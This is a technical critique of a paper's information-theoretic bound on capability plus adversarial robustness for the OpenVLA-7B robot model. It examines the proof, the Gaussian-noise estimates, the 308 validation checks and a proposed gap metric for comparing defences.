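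Let A* be an expert's action, A the model's action on the clean input X, and Ã its action on the perturbed input X̃. Tai proves that

I(A*;A) + I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X̃).

Tai calls the first term capability and the next two together robustness. The subtraction is meant to stop a model from gaining credit by copying the perturbation into its actions. The right side contains the entropy of the task and the information that the perturbed input carries about the original.

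The proof has three steps:

1. Capability is at most H(A*), because nothing can remove more uncertainty about the expert's action than there is.
2. A depends only on X, and Ã only on X̃. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives I(A;Ã) ≤ I(A;X̃) ≤ I(X;X̃).
3. I(A;δ) cannot be negative, so subtracting it cannot increase the left side.

Adding the three gives the bound, which holds however the adversary chooses δ.

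Tai estimates H(A*) at about 26 nats and I(X;X̃) at about 5,000 nats for a perturbation budget of 4/255. OpenVLA-7B's measured capability was 2.7 to 9.0 nats across four groups of tasks, and its robustness was 0.9 to 1.5 nats. A second version of the bound replaces X and X̃ with the outputs of the model's image encoder, which lowers the entire right side to between 86 and 142 nats at 8/255.

The model's limited set of actions gives a lower ceiling without any estimate of I(X;X̃). OpenVLA-7B represents each action as seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so H(A) is at most 7 ln 256, or 38.8 nats. I(A;Ã) cannot exceed H(A), so capability and robustness add up to at most about 65 nats under any attack. This is lower than Tai's encoder-specific ceiling for every group of tasks and every budget, though only barely in one case.

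### Two limits that do not compete

Tai concludes that any change to a model's architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed total. The proof does not support this, because it bounds each term separately and then adds the bounds. If two exams each have a maximum score of 100, the combined score is at most 200, but a high score on one does not lower the score on the other.

In Tai's example, capability and robustness both reach their maxima. The expert's action is the input, the model outputs its input unchanged, and the perturbation is noise that does not depend on the input. For instance, if X is a fair bit that noise flips with probability 0.1, capability is 1 bit, equal to H(A*), and robustness is 0.531 bits, equal to I(X;X̃). Tai presents the example as proof that the bound is tight, but it also shows that the bound alone does not force a trade-off.

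A real adversary chooses δ after seeing X, so a trade-off could still exist under attack. Proving it would take a different argument. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues works because the same answer is right for a clean input and wrong for an attacked one, but Tai's proof contains no such link between the two terms.

Tai's measure of robustness also differs from robust accuracy. A robot that always makes the same movement scores zero, even though no attack can change its movement. Suppose instead that adding one fixed pattern to every image makes a robot turn left when it should turn right, and right when it should turn left. If both turns are equally common, the robot gets the highest possible score for two actions, 0.69 nats, while always turning the wrong way.

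The subtracted term, I(A;δ), is also hard to measure. Tai replaces δ with its largest pixel change, which usually equals the full budget under a multi-step attack. A nearly constant number carries almost no information about A, so the estimate is close to zero whatever the true value of I(A;δ). If the attack gives each image its own perturbation, δ identifies the image and therefore the action, so I(A;δ) equals H(A) and robustness cannot be above zero.

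### Gaussian noise in place of an attack

To estimate I(X;X̃), Tai treats δ as Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. If the noise has variance σ² and the images have variances λᵢ along their principal directions, then

I(X;X̃) ≤ Σ ½ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

This formula is a valid upper bound for such noise, but not for every attack within the budget, although Tai uses it for both. The adversary can always choose δ = 0, which makes X̃ equal to X and gives I(X;X̃) its largest possible value, H(X). A larger budget still permits this choice, so the true upper bound over all attacks cannot fall as the budget grows. Tai's estimate, however, falls from 5,970 nats at 2/255 to 2,888 nats at 16/255.

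Actual attacks may also preserve all the information. If an attack follows a fixed rule and never turns two different images into the same one, X̃ still identifies X, so I(X;X̃) equals H(X). Nobody knows H(X) for these images, so the true value of I(X;X̃) could be above or below Tai's estimate.

The estimate can be too low even for Gaussian noise, because Tai computed the variances from 1,500 images. A sample of that size can show variance in at most 1,499 of the 49,152 directions in image space, and any variance in the remaining directions would add to the sum.

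A ceiling calculated for noise could be valid if robustness were defined as the lowest value over all allowed attacks, because noise within the budget is one of those attacks. Tai's experiments instead measure robustness under a gradient attack and compare it with the noise ceiling.

### What 308 checks can show

Tai reports that the inequality held in all 308 cases tested. Of these, 252 came from an artificial Gaussian problem, 48 from gradient attacks on OpenVLA-7B, four from an attack without gradients, and four from tests using sequences of ten actions.

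A proved inequality cannot fail when the quantities are correct, so a violation would have pointed to a mistake in the estimates or the code. The absence of violations tests only those, not the theorem, and it tests the estimates weakly. In the 48 gradient-attack cases, the left side was at most about 11 nats, while the right side averaged about 2,900 nats even at the largest budget, where it was lowest. An estimate of the left side could have been 200 times too small without causing a violation. No behaviour of the model could have caused one either, because the true left side can never exceed about 65 nats.

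The estimates contained large errors. A neural estimator gave negative values for I(A;Ã) in all 48 cases, which is impossible for mutual information, so Tai relied mainly on a binned estimate. In a separate test with 256-dimensional data, the neural estimator was off by 93%, and the inequality still held every time. Tai argues that such bias is harmless because it lowers the left side of the inequality, but this would also hide a violation.

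Tai also proposes using the gap between the two sides to compare defences. The encoder-specific gap correlated negatively with the success rate across eight combinations of task group and attack (−0.84), but the gap correlated positively with the success rate when only the budget varied (+0.96).

The negative correlation depends on how Tai calculated the gap for unattacked images. For one group of tasks, the reported gap is 17.9 nats. This is H(A*) minus capability and robustness, without adding the mutual information between the clean and perturbed inputs. That information is greatest when the image is unperturbed, so including it would make the gap larger without an attack than with one, and would probably reverse the correlation. Each success rate also comes from only six attempts.
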